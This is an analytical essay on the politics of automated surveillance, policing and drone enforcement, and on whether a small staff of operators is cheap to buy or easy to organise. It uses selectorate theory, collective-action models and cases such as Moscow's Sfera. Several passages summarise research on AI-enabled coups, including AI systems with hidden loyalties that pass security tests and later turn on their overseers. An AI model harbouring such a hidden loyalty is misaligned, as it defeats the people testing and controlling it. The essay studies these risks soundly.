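# Buying or Facing a Small Technical Elite: Collective Action among the Operators of Automated Enforcement

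## What is the paradox?

Every ruler depends on other people, such as police, soldiers, censors and informers, to enforce orders. Automated enforcement is surveillance, censorship, policing or armed force in which software and machines do most of the work. It reduces the number of people the ruler depends on to a small staff of operators, the engineers, administrators and security specialists whose work or credentials keep the system running. It is disputed whether a ruler is safer with such a staff than with a large police force, because two plausible arguments draw opposite conclusions from the staff's small size.

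In an invented example with round numbers, a ruler employs 100,000 police at $20,000 each a year, or $2 billion in all. The ruler then buys cameras, message-scanning software and armed drones, dismisses the police, and keeps 200 engineers to run everything. The finance minister is pleased because he could pay every engineer $1 million a year and still spend only a tenth of the old sum. The security chief is worried because the engineers could all meet in one room and agree to stop work, which 100,000 officers could never have done.

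Enforcement is at least moving towards needing fewer people. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor write in their chapter of Ogden and Hagen's *Digital Repression* (2023) that building a surveillance force once meant recruiting, training and arming "thousands of loyal cadres", whereas a government can now buy the tools and train a few people to use them. The signs of this change in armed force are more recent. The trade news site DroneXL (2026) reports that the Chinese military demonstrated a single operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones in January 2026. According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries about too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

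A demonstration flight is very different from policing a country, and none of this establishes that 200 people could do it. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about military technology and forms of government, says they could not, because no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or expel nearly everyone. On this view, a ruler still needs people to accept the government as legitimate. The paradox concerns what would follow if so few people were enough.

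### The cheap-loyalty argument

The finance minister's reasoning, set out in steps, is this:

1. The ruler stays in power only while the operators keep the system running.
2. The operators keep it running as long as the ruler pays each of them enough.
3. Automation has cut the number of people to pay from 100,000 to 200.
4. Therefore loyalty costs the ruler less than it did.

The ruler rewards people with private goods, which only the recipient enjoys. For an engineer, these are salary, a good flat, or immunity from prosecution.

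Two further terms come from selectorate theory, which explains how leaders of all kinds keep their jobs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) defines the selectorate (S) as the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay. In a tennis club where 60 members may vote for the chair and 31 votes are enough, S is 60 and W is 31. A chair who needs 31 votes has good reason to resurface the courts, but one who needed only two could give those two members free coaching and neglect the courts. The theory similarly predicts that when W is small, government leaders spend on private goods for their supporters and neglect everyone else.

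Engineers do not vote for the ruler, so "selectorate" here means everyone able to do the operators' job. Its size matters because each engineer can judge from it how easily the ruler could find a replacement.

A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on selectorate theory, says that a leader always has rivals and must pay the coalition just enough that its members would not do better by defecting. In the talk, defecting means leaving the leader's side. Operators defect in a narrower sense when they refuse to enforce the ruler's orders, which they can do without backing any rival.

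The word "cheap" in the conclusion is ambiguous, because it could refer to the price of loyalty per person or in total. At $1 million a year, an engineer costs fifty times as much as a policeman did, but the ruler needs only one five-hundredth as many people, so the total bill is a tenth of what it was. The engineers would cost more than the police did only if the price of each rose above $10 million a year, 500 times what a policeman cost.

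The forum comment *The relevant section of The Dictator's Handbook is the following* quotes a worked example from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular book on selectorate theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. In a country of 100 people with a total income of $100,000, the winning coalition has two members, who receive half the income, or $25,000 each. The other 98 people share the rest, about $510 apiece. The two supporters are expensive both per head and in total. A small coalition leaves the ruler few people to pay, but its size does not by itself determine what they cost.

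Writers on digital repression usually have the total in mind, but some go further. Feldstein writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* that AI "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems", which arise when people hired to do a job have aims of their own. In an interview with the Human Rights Foundation, he adds that AI tools can be expensive to develop but are cheaper for an autocrat than old-fashioned security forces and carry less political risk. In a 2020 commentary, the think tank CNAS points out that nobody has to pay a software program to read people's text messages. That is true, but somebody has to pay the people who keep the program running, and the security chief doubts that the political risk is lower. Machines may well be more obedient than policemen, but that doesn't mean their engineers are.

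There is some evidence that regimes with these tools last longer. Of the 91 dictatorships that had survived more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and Frantz and Kendall-Taylor report that the survivors had significantly higher levels of digital repression on average. This is a correlation, and their most direct evidence is for a lower risk of protest, which tells us little about the danger from the people who operate the tools.

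### The easy-revolt argument

The security chief accepts the finance minister's first step and then goes elsewhere:

1. The ruler stays in power only while the operators keep the system running.
2. The operators can stop it if enough of them refuse together.
3. A few people can agree, and trust each other to act, more easily than many can.
4. Automation has cut the number of people who would have to agree.
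5. Therefore revolt is easier than it was.

"Revolt" covers two distinct acts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes both as restraints on any government: its security forces can overthrow it, or allow others to, and they can refuse to follow certain orders. For an engineer, refusal could mean leaving a crashed server down, and a coup attempt could mean turning the drones on the palace. Refusal requires less of people, though a ruler may punish it just as harshly.

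Suppose that all 200 engineers would be glad to see the ruler gone. His departure would then be a collective good for them, a benefit that reaches every member of a group whether or not they helped to produce it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement even for households that didn't pay for it. Collective goods invite free riding, which is leaving others to produce a benefit that one will enjoy anyway. An engineer who refuses to cooperate with the ruler risks prison, so each has a strong reason to let somebody else refuse first, and if they all reason this way, the ruler stays in power.

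Being few helps a group act together partly because each person's choice is more likely to matter. A person is pivotal when their choice alone decides the outcome, given what the others do. If a stalled car takes four people to push and three are already pushing, the fourth is pivotal. If six are already pushing, a seventh makes no difference and may as well not help. One policeman in 100,000 can be nearly certain that his own refusal won't decide the outcome, but an engineer on a staff of 200 has less reason to assume that.

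The difference depends on both the size of the staff, n, and the blocking number, k, which is the smallest number of operators who can stop or redirect the system by acting together. For example, a five-a-side football team with a squad of seven has an n of 7 and a k of 3, because if three players stay at home, too few are left to play.

Say that any 20 of the 200 engineers can bring the system down. Then the ruler must keep at least 181 of them at work, since with 180 he has already lost 20. When the operators are interchangeable in this way, the general rule is

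W = n − k + 1

and it behaves oddly at the extremes. If any single engineer can stop everything (k = 1), the ruler needs the loyalty of all 200. If each engineer could run the whole system alone (k = 200), one loyal engineer is enough, and the other 199 can refuse together without effect. Two rulers with the same payroll can therefore be in very different positions. The security chief's fourth step is really a claim about k, and a fall in n does not guarantee it.

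Research on coups includes similar reasoning. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with a coup that a small group could carry out using highly advanced AI. The plotters would not have to be disgruntled operators, but operators would have a head start because they already run the machinery.

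### When the two arguments collide

The two conclusions are logically compatible. Loyalty could be cheap and revolt easy at the same time, so the ruler would pay little in wages but still have much to fear. The conclusions conflict when he asks whether he is safer with 200 engineers than he was with 100,000 police.

Even then, there is a conflict only if the people the ruler can buy are the same people who can organize. If the engineers are scattered over 200 sites under false names and have never met, he may be able to buy them all, while they have no way to agree on anything. In that case the finance minister is right. If the control room is staffed by committed opponents whom no salary would win over, the security chief is right. The people who can be bought and the people who can organize may also be different groups. The ruler might pay a fortune to ten engineers who hold the master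 credentials while the other 190 meet in secret. The outcome then depends on whether the 190 can stop the system without the ten.

The problem is hard in the ordinary case, where each engineer would take the bonus but would also join a refusal if enough colleagues did. The bonus deters refusal because an engineer who refuses loses it. But engineers who can refuse together can also ask together for a larger bonus, so how easily they can organize affects how large a bonus it takes to keep them loyal. The argument about bonuses and the argument about organizing therefore have to be settled together.

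The paradox also has a lower limit. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI that followed their commands performed the key functions of the state. At that point n is zero, with nobody to pay and nobody to revolt. The same paper warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely, and it lists people at the companies building the military among the possible culprits. Both warnings can be right, at different stages. The paradox applies only while the machines need builders and maintainers, because the ruler depends on those people and is also in danger from them.

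### Where the pieces come from

The security chief's third step comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at providing themselves with collective goods. The finance minister's reasoning resembles selectorate theory. Both arguments reflect an older worry, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, that armed guards strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to remove him.

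Cuttner's (2021) dissertation on dictators' inner circles, *Frenemies*, comes close to joining the last two. In Cuttner's account, a dictator keeps a small coalition loyal by giving its members power, riches and access, which they can easily turn against her. The easy-revolt argument adds that these allies are also dangerous because there are so few of them.

The political scientist José Kaire thinks a ruler could benefit from a new technical elite. In the interview *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) explains that a dictator whose established elites are strong risks a coup if he loses them. If China's AI sector is producing newcomers who owe their rise to the leader's favour, he could rely on them instead and deal more freely with the old guard. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this goes. He is also discussing a sector's elite, including entrepreneurs, and a leader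 whose favour engineers depend on has less hold over those whose skills he cannot replace.

A reader replying to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* comes closest to raising the combined question. The reader suggests that liberty arises when the most effective soldiers form a class wealthy and educated enough to organize, and so large that it takes a vote to find out how to please them. The reader contrasts them with charioteers, a small elite who could hold power because nobody else could build chariots, and then imagines a future in which tens or hundreds of technology bosses motivate thousands or tens of thousands of exceptionally skilled AI engineers while the rest of the population lives under surveillance. The reader considers both pleasing the decisive class and its capacity to organize, but attributes that capacity to wealth and education, and does not ask whether being few would make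 the engineers easier to please or easier to unite.

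## Who runs automated enforcement, and how many of them could stop it?

The 200 engineers in the example do every job, from mending cameras to guarding passwords. Real enforcement systems divide that work among chip makers, software firms, city departments and police forces. Most of the people involved could walk out without stopping the system, though a few might be able to stop it alone. We can tell them apart by asking, for each job, what would happen if the people who do it stopped working and how soon the ruler could replace them.

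Much of the public evidence comes from Moscow, where the metro's face-recognition system, Sfera, takes fares and helps police find protesters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) follows Sfera and five other AI systems from conception to use. Russian public-private partnerships developed Sfera. In Xinjiang, in western China, the regional Public Security Bureau developed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools surveillance data on the Uyghur minority. Unit 8200 of the Israeli military built Lavender, which recommended people in Gaza as targets. Lavender is used to fight a war rather than to keep a government in office, but it shows what can happen when people approve decisions that software proposes.

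### From the chip to the arrest

Chip makers are the furthest removed from daily operations, and their refusal takes the longest to have an effect. Nvidia, whose processors speed up face matching, stopped selling to Russian companies in March 2022, when the United States imposed export controls. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* cites Reuters' claim that Russian customs records show imports continuing through that October. The policing also continued. In Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, people describe how officers stopped them in the metro at tense moments, such as after the mass draft of September 2022. Chips already in servers keep working after their maker stops selling, so an embargo mainly hampers expansion and repair.

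A cloud company could act faster, because the ruler's software would be running on its machines and it could close his account in an afternoon. He would then need other machines and a copy of his data. If he had both ready, he might have the system running again in days, but without the copy he might have to start again. If the company is foreign, his police cannot reach it. But its executives or its government would normally decide whether to cut him off, and an individual engineer there may have little say.

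Moscow has some protection against losing a software developer. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow’s facial recognition system* (2022) quotes the city's information technology department as saying that four algorithms process every camera's video at the same time and a formula combines their results. If one developer withdrew, three algorithms would remain. The metro may already have lost one. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia’s surveillance machine* (2024) reports that the Russian firm NtechLab told Reuters in 2023 that the metro no longer used its software. NtechLab would not comment on the rest of the city, so the metro's case is only weak evidence of how well Moscow copes without the firm.

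NtechLab also said that the customer manages its software independently. If so, the installed version would keep matching faces even if all the developers stopped work. The ruler would lose updates and repairs, but that might not matter for months.

He could also look for other developers, and China has many. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) identified 7,837 Chinese firms producing face-recognition AI, of which 1,095 had won at least one contract from public security agencies. The people who prepare training data are even easier to replace. In *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found online gig workers being paid pennies a task to train face-recognition algorithms for Moscow's suppliers. Counting these workers increases n without changing k.

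Maintenance staff vary more in what they could do. The investigative outlet VSquare describes a Russian network that connects cameras in public places to a centre for processing the video. If the technicians who repair the cameras stopped work, the cameras would fail one at a time. Staff at the centre could do more damage, because all the video passes through it. But unattended servers may run for weeks before something fails, and many people know how to run them. A stoppage by security staff might take effect more quickly or more slowly, depending on whether anyone is trying to break in. A system under constant attack may not last long without them.

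Administrators have a different kind of power because their credentials, the passwords and keys that control the system, let them change it or lock other people out. If one administrator has sole access, k equals 1, however many thousands of people work on the rest. How soon the ruler can replace her depends on his preparations. If a copy of the keys is in a safe, he can simply retrieve it, but if she has encrypted the data and nobody else has the key, he may never recover the data.

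The next group is the people who approve what the software recommends. The Israeli military says that analysts check whether Lavender's targets meet the criteria of international law and the military's own directives. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that analysts spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male. At that pace, one analyst could approve 180 people in an hour. If the analysts had refused, their commanders could have trained others to do a 20-second check almost at once, or dropped the check. Approvers can block a system only if it cannot proceed without their approval, and Lavender let its operators defer to the machine.

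The last step still requires police officers, who stop and arrest the people that automated systems identify. In 2021, police in the Moscow metro detained the photo blogger Georgy Malets on his way to a rally. According to Reuters' *Face control* (2021), they told him that a "Face-ID" camera system had identified him, and took him to a police station. Reuters later interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations, and all but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them.

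If all of Moscow's officers refused, Sfera could still produce names, but nobody would arrest the people named. The ruler would have to recruit and train thousands of replacements, so a government that uses a system like Sfera cannot yet dismiss its police. If only one station refused, the ruler could send officers from another. The arresting officers therefore add many people to n, but their own blocking number is high.

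### What sets the blocking number

An enforcement system needs several of these jobs done at once, so its blocking number, k, is that of the part that the fewest people can stop. If it takes 5,000 police, six people at the processing centre or one administrator to halt the system, then k is 1. Spare capacity raises the number of people needed to stop the part it backs up. If the ruler builds a second centre that could carry the whole load, and halting that one would take five people, then stopping both centres takes eleven. (He may also want two teams so that each can watch the other.) But the administrator could still halt the system alone, so k remains 1 until the ruler deals with her.

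The rule W = n − k + 1 fails here because these operators are not interchangeable. Under this rule, the ruler would have to keep all of them loyal, but he needs only the administrator and enough of the others to keep each part running, and he can lose many policemen.

He could protect himself against a lone administrator by requiring two people to approve each command. Whether this makes a stoppage harder depends on how many administrators there are. Let m people hold keys, and let every important command, including a shutdown and the routine commands that keep the system going, need r of them to sign. Any r of them can then issue a shutdown. Alternatively, m − r + 1 of them can refuse to sign, which leaves too few for the routine commands. The blocking number is whichever is smaller:

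k = min(r, m − r + 1)

With five administrators it works out like this:

| Signatures required (r) | People needed to issue a command | People needed to block by refusing | Blocking number (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Requiring a second signature raises k from 1 to 2, because one angry administrator can no longer shut everything down. Requiring all five signatures lowers k to 1 again, because each administrator then has a veto. A ruler with only two administrators therefore cannot use a two-person rule to prevent a stoppage, since either of them can cause one by not showing up for work.

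The table also shows why stopping a system may take fewer people than redirecting it. When four signatures are required, two administrators can paralyse the system, but it takes four to give it new orders. Redirecting is likely to be even harder in practice, because engineers who want to turn drones on the palace must also choose the targets and keep loyal colleagues from shutting the system down.

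A developer might avoid these difficulties by acting before delivery. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, warns that someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. One well-placed person might then redirect a force that no small group of its operators could redirect. The report's remedies include buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both would raise the number of people needed to redirect the force.

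Any blocking number also depends on how long the stoppage is assumed to last. Suppose the processing centre can run unattended for 30 days and the ruler can hire a new staff in 20. The whole staff could then walk out without interrupting the system. But if they change the passwords before they leave, and the ruler needs 20 days to get back in, he has no working system for those 20 days. Stopping work is effective only if the system fails before replacements are ready. Whether operators only stop work or also lock the ruler out therefore matters at least as much as whether there are 20 of them or 200.

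A system's layout also affects how many people could stop it. Sfera and IJOP are the most centralized of the six systems that Sania and colleagues examined. Sania and colleagues argue that central control suits authoritarian uses partly because fewer institutions can veto or constrain the system. They mean outside checks such as legal oversight. Inside the system, centralization may have the opposite effect, because if all the video passes through one building, the people who work there have a power over it that scattered operators lack. By contrast, the American company Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its users include police, businesses and homeowners' associations. Sania and colleagues think such a network is hard to dismantle because nobody is in charge of all of it. A strike at one site would leave the rest running, though a strike at the company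 itself might not.

SlimmeCheck, a model that Amsterdam's city government built to detect welfare fraud, is the only one of the six to have been formally dismantled. City officials chose to end it after a series of audits for bias, so the case provides little evidence of what its engineers could have done against the officials' wishes.

### Fewer police, or different police?

The best evidence on whether automation reduces the number of people a ruler needs is a by-product of a study by Beraja and colleagues, who examined whether face recognition helps the Chinese government suppress unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found 28,023 public security contracts with face-recognition firms.

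The researchers first asked whether unrest leads police to buy the technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police might have been buying more in those places anyway, so the researchers made a second estimate using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

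It is harder to establish whether the purchases work, because police buy the most AI where they face the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people out to protest. Where police had previously bought one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no noticeable difference, which suggests that policing explains the effect rather than a general taste for technology. The result is noisier than the one on purchases, and its simplest version is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The researchers do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

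The finding on staff takes up only a few lines. A year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and a significantly larger share of new recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. The researchers' explanation is that AI can take over some patrol work but creates a need for people to analyse its output.

This partly supports the premise that automation saves labour. The main text reports the direction of both changes but not their size, and a department that recruits fewer people than before can still be growing. Desk officers who read the software's alerts may also have no power to switch it off. The study gives some reason to think that n is falling, or at least growing more slowly, but no information about k.

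Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, found that in US federal agencies with more jobs exposed to AI, the share of routine work fell and the number of expert roles grew between 2019 and 2024. This resembles the Chinese shift towards skilled staff, but it is a correlation and covers government work in general. In a New Hampshire police trial described in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, officers who used AI to draft their reports saved no meaningful amount of time, although they felt more efficient. Matthew Barter, the police officer behind the trial, thinks they spent the time checking and correcting the drafts. The trial tested a 2024 tool on a single task, and a better tool might do more.

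### Forecasts of rule without helpers

The strongest claims about how few people a ruler will need are predictions. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2025) expects a largely automated police force to need far fewer people than a traditional one, so a commander will have fewer officers to enlist before he can monopolize force. At the extreme, he writes, one person controlling the system could dominate an area with no human allies.

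Tokson has evidence that human helpers restrain a leader. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. Tokson argues that machines would have obeyed. That may be right, but the episode shows only what a ruler could gain by replacing soldiers, and today's police robots are far from able to replace them. Some of the Chinese robots he describes can knock a suspect over or fire a net, while others recognize a wanted person and follow him until the police arrive.

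Tokson says that any small group with command privileges over the machines could marshal dominant force. An administrator with those privileges could do this as well as a general, so the automation that frees a commander from relying on his officers could also let an administrator stage a coup against the ruler without the officers' help.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police, intelligence services and military. This need has restrained them, partly because those people come from the population. A government that does too much harm to the communities its soldiers come from risks losing the soldiers. The paper predicts that automation could weaken this restraint, along with the staff's power to refuse orders.

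Some of that could happen long before the staff disappears. A force of 100,000 police has relatives in most towns, whereas 200 engineers might come from a few universities and live in the same few districts. The ruler could then treat the rest of the country badly without harming anyone the engineers know. The engineers could still stop the system, but they might have less reason to.

Forethought goes further and predicts that leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. A successful plotter could then discard the people who had helped him seize power. The report says this depends on AI much more advanced than what existed when it came out in April 2025, and on governments and armies installing it. Forethought also does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law.

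Staff play a small part in its illustrations of how that pressure might fail, and they never stop work together. In one, engineers at an AI company ask for extra ethical constraints on a system that will replace senior engineers, and management overrules them. In another, a president fills the government with loyal AI while officials resign in protest, and the resignations don't stop him. Threatening to resign has little effect once a replacement is ready, but the engineers could still have withheld their work while they were building the system.

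## Why should a small group be cheap to buy?

As long as a ruler needs engineers, he has to keep them from defecting. Selectorate theory explains in detail what that costs, but it supports the finance minister less than he might expect. In the theory, supporters are cheap mainly because the next ruler could do without them, and that may not be true of the people who run an enforcement system.

### How a ruler outbids a rival

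Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model the theory as a game that repeats indefinitely. In each round the ruler has a fixed budget. He picks his winning coalition (W) from the selectorate (S), announces what he will spend on public goods for everyone and on private goods for the coalition, and keeps the rest. A challenger then proposes her own coalition and a way to spend the same budget. The selectorate chooses between them, and the winner carries out the offer.

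A small coalition gets mostly private goods because few people share the money. In one example, $1,000 would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A ruler with ten supporters can give them $100 each instead, and they prefer the cash. With 100 supporters, the cash comes to only $10 each, so they prefer the public good.

The challenger can promise to spend the whole budget, because she has nothing to lose. The ruler can match the value of that promise for less money, because his supporters are surer of their future with him. Every leader in the model likes some people more than others, perhaps out of friendship or shared ideology. Everyone knows the ruler's favourites, who already form his coalition, but nobody learns who the challenger's are until she takes office and rebuilds the coalition around them. An engineer who helps her win gets one large payment, but his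 chance of a place in her lasting coalition is W/S, where W is the number of engineers she needs and S is the number of people who could do the job. If she needs ten and 1,000 could do it, his chance is 1%.

Coalition members stay loyal because they fear exclusion. They fear it more when the selectorate is larger, so the ruler can pay them less. He can also pay patient supporters less, because they care more about the later payments they would lose. He has to pay more in total to keep a larger coalition.

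### The price in a stripped-down model

The published model includes public goods, personal likings and the declining value of each extra dollar. The version below leaves out all three so that we can derive the price of loyalty in a few lines. The ruler pays every member of his coalition the same amount and makes no offers that depend on whether a person is pivotal. He falls if any member deserts him, a rule from the lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*.

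Let B be the yearly budget and m the amount the ruler spends on his coalition each year. (The letter m no longer refers to people with keys.) Let d be the weight that supporters put on next year's money compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Each supporter then compares two prospects:

- **Staying loyal** brings m/W every year. That stream of payments is worth (m/W) ÷ (1 − d) today.
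- **Defecting** brings B/W this year, because the challenger offers everything. From next year she spends only m, as the ruler did, and the defector has a W/S chance of a share. Those later years are worth (W/S) × (m/W) × d ÷ (1 − d) today.

The ruler pays just enough to make the two equal. Multiplying both sides by W(1 − d) gives

m = B(1 − d) + d(W/S)m

and solving for m gives

m = B(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S)

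In this model, loyalty is cheap because supporters are replaceable, not because they are few. With d at 0.9, ten operators drawn from 1,000 candidates cost about 10% of the budget, while ten drawn from only 12 cost 40%. The ruler pays ten people in both cases, but with only 12 candidates a challenger would have to keep most of the current ten, so they have little to fear from a change of ruler.

The formula contains W and S only as a ratio, so 1,000 operators drawn from 100,000 candidates also cost about 10%. This is awkward for the finance minister. Suppose that his ruler controls $20 billion a year and must keep every member of his staff:

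| Staff | People able to do the job | Share of budget | Total per year | Each person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 police | 10 million | 10.1% | $2 billion | $20,200 |
| 200 engineers | 20,000 | 10.1% | $2 billion | $10.1 million |
| 200 engineers | 240 | 40% | $8 billion | $40 million |

Replacing the police with engineers saves little at best, because a rival can also divide her offer among fewer people. The minister planned to pay each engineer $1 million a year, which is worth $10 million today if it continues indefinitely. A rival who promised the whole treasury could offer each engineer $100 million at once. The bill stays the same if the pool of candidates shrinks in the same proportion as the workforce, and it quadruples if only 240 people can do the work. Even if all 10 million could do it, the bill would fall by less than 1%.

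He might reply that a rival has no treasury to hand over until she has won, and that she may then forget who helped her. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* makes an assumption like this. In the slides' model, the challenger draws her coalition at random as soon as she takes office, with no special payment for the people who put her there. If she offers only private goods, the ruler's cost falls to

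m = (W/S) × B

Buying ten operators from a pool of 1,000 candidates then costs 1% of the budget, and buying 200 engineers from a pool of 20,000 costs $1 million each, which matches the minister's figure. But if only 240 people can do the job, each engineer costs $83 million. The minister is right only if rivals cannot pay in advance and engineers are easy to replace.

### Are engineers easy to replace?

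Some operators are easy to replace, such as the gig workers who label training data, but an administrator who holds the only keys may have no substitute. The number of people who could do a given job also depends on how long they have to learn it. Perhaps 12 people could take over a failing system tonight, while 1,000 could learn it within a year. Scarcity therefore protects an engineer only until someone else learns his job, and a new ruler might train successors for a year before dismissing the old engineers.

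An engineer could also fear the next ruler for reasons unrelated to skill. If he helped to imprison her friends, she may prefer to prosecute him, however useful he is. In the stripped-down model, his own estimate of his chance of keeping his place then replaces W/S. If ten engineers with only two possible replacements between them all put that chance at 10%, the price of their loyalty drops from 40% of the budget to 11%. This gives the ruler a reason to involve scarce engineers in acts that his rivals would punish.

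The ruler can also enlarge the pool by training more people or accepting less able ones. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up with loyal but incompetent subordinates, and that the bodies meant to inform them fail to do so. An incompetent administrator could lose the database in an afternoon, whereas a ruler may survive an incompetent minister for years. For the most technical jobs, hiring less able people may do him more harm than the savings in pay are worth.

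The 40% figure depends on the rule that a single desertion brings the ruler down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that he falls only if he loses his coalition and a challenger assembles a full one. When W is more than about half of S, he can survive by keeping enough supporters that the challenger can't fill hers. If a coalition needs ten of 12 candidates, for example, three loyal engineers are enough to stop any challenger, who could recruit at most nine.

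That works against a rival but not against a refusal to work. If seven of the ten engineers stop work, neither the ruler nor the challenger can run the system. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a leader to recruit more supporters than he needs if he could fall without a challenger assembling a full coalition. A ruler with only 12 candidates can add two at most, so the stricter rule is probably closer to his position.

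### What the tests found

Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. Bausch (2014), in *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, found that leaders under autocratic rules earned more for themselves and invested less in public goods than leaders under democratic rules did. To study how leaders keep a coalition together, Bausch (2015), in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, had leaders play a game against other groups, share out the winnings within their own group and then stand for re-selection.

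Leaders who needed only a few supporters were more likely to target particular people with private goods. In later rounds, people who had backed such a leader received more private goods than those who had not, but backing a leader with a large coalition brought no such advantage. The small-coalition leaders also earned more over time, which Bausch takes as a sign that they narrow their coalitions once they are secure.

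These findings fit the idea that a leader can hold a small coalition with private rewards and still have plenty left over. But they concern the coalition's size and do not show what happens when its members become hard to replace. Laboratory participants also do not risk prison for choosing the wrong side.

The evidence from real governments is more disputed. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tested the theory across countries. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so a fair test has to separate the effect of W from everything else about democracy. The book calculated how much of each country's democracy score W and S could predict, then used only the unexplained remainder as its control. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2006) reanalysed the statistics and proved that this method attributes to W everything it shares with democracy,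 just as leaving democracy out altogether would.

Clarke and Stone then reran the regressions with the democracy score itself and made the same correction for income and other controls. Of 17 results in the book's chapter on economic growth, 11 lost statistical significance or reversed direction. In the chapter on public goods, 22 of 53 did, and 18 of the remaining 31 shrank by at least half. In one reversal that bears directly on cost, governments with larger coalitions spent less under the corrected controls, whereas in the book they spent more, as the theory predicts.

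The same regressions indirectly test replaceability. If a large selectorate makes supporters cheap, governments with a larger S should spend less. In both the original and the corrected analyses, they spent more. This is weak evidence against the theory, because government spending includes roads and pensions as well as rewards for loyalty, and the book's authors call their measures crude. Clarke and Stone's work was also followed by a retest, which the theory's authors published in 2008 and Bausch cites.

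In a more recent model, loyalty gets cheaper the longer a leader stays in office. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles* (2026), drop the assumption that a new leader knows at once whom he likes. Instead, he learns this gradually and removes the supporters he distrusts. Suppose that he would eventually distrust half of them, and that each year he identifies half of the untrustworthy ones who remain. A supporter's risk of dismissal is then 25% in the first year and, for those who survive, 17% in the second, 10% in the third and under 6% in the fourth. As the risk falls, a place in the coalition becomes more valuable, so the leader can offer less without losing anybody.

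Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. Rewards fell with tenure, but only by about 13% of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth years. When the researchers looked only at changes within each leader's tenure, most of the policy results lost statistical significance, although the declines in freedom of assembly and freedom from torture remained significant. Their measure of rewards combines fair access to public services, corruption and freedom of assembly, so it is a very indirect measure of what supporters earn. They also got similar results when they replaced coalition size with a standard democracy score, which leaves Clarke and Stone's objection unresolved.

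If the effect is real, it counts against the finance minister at first. A ruler who replaces his police with engineers starts with people he does not yet know and who are unsure whether he will keep them, so their loyalty would cost most in the early years.

### Why believe the ruler's promise?

The simplified model assumes that the ruler will keep paying, but supporters often have reason to doubt this. According to Melnick and colleagues, six of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet, appointed in 1959, had lost their posts by the end of 1960. An engineer who expects similar treatment will not accept a low salary now in return for promises of future pay.

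Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, treats a ruler's difficulty in convincing supporters that he will pay them as the central problem of autocratic rule. In Myerson's model, a ruler collects an island's income and needs captains to fight challengers, who arrive at random. The captains fight in return for pay after the victory. But the ruler does not need them between battles, so he is tempted to keep the money. If he could replace any captain at no cost, he would have no reason to pay any of them, and captains who foresaw this would not fight for him.

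This result reverses the lesson of selectorate theory. When many people want his job, an engineer is afraid to desert to a rival, which lowers the price of his loyalty. But his own ruler can then also cheat him and replace him, so even a high promised salary is worth little to him.

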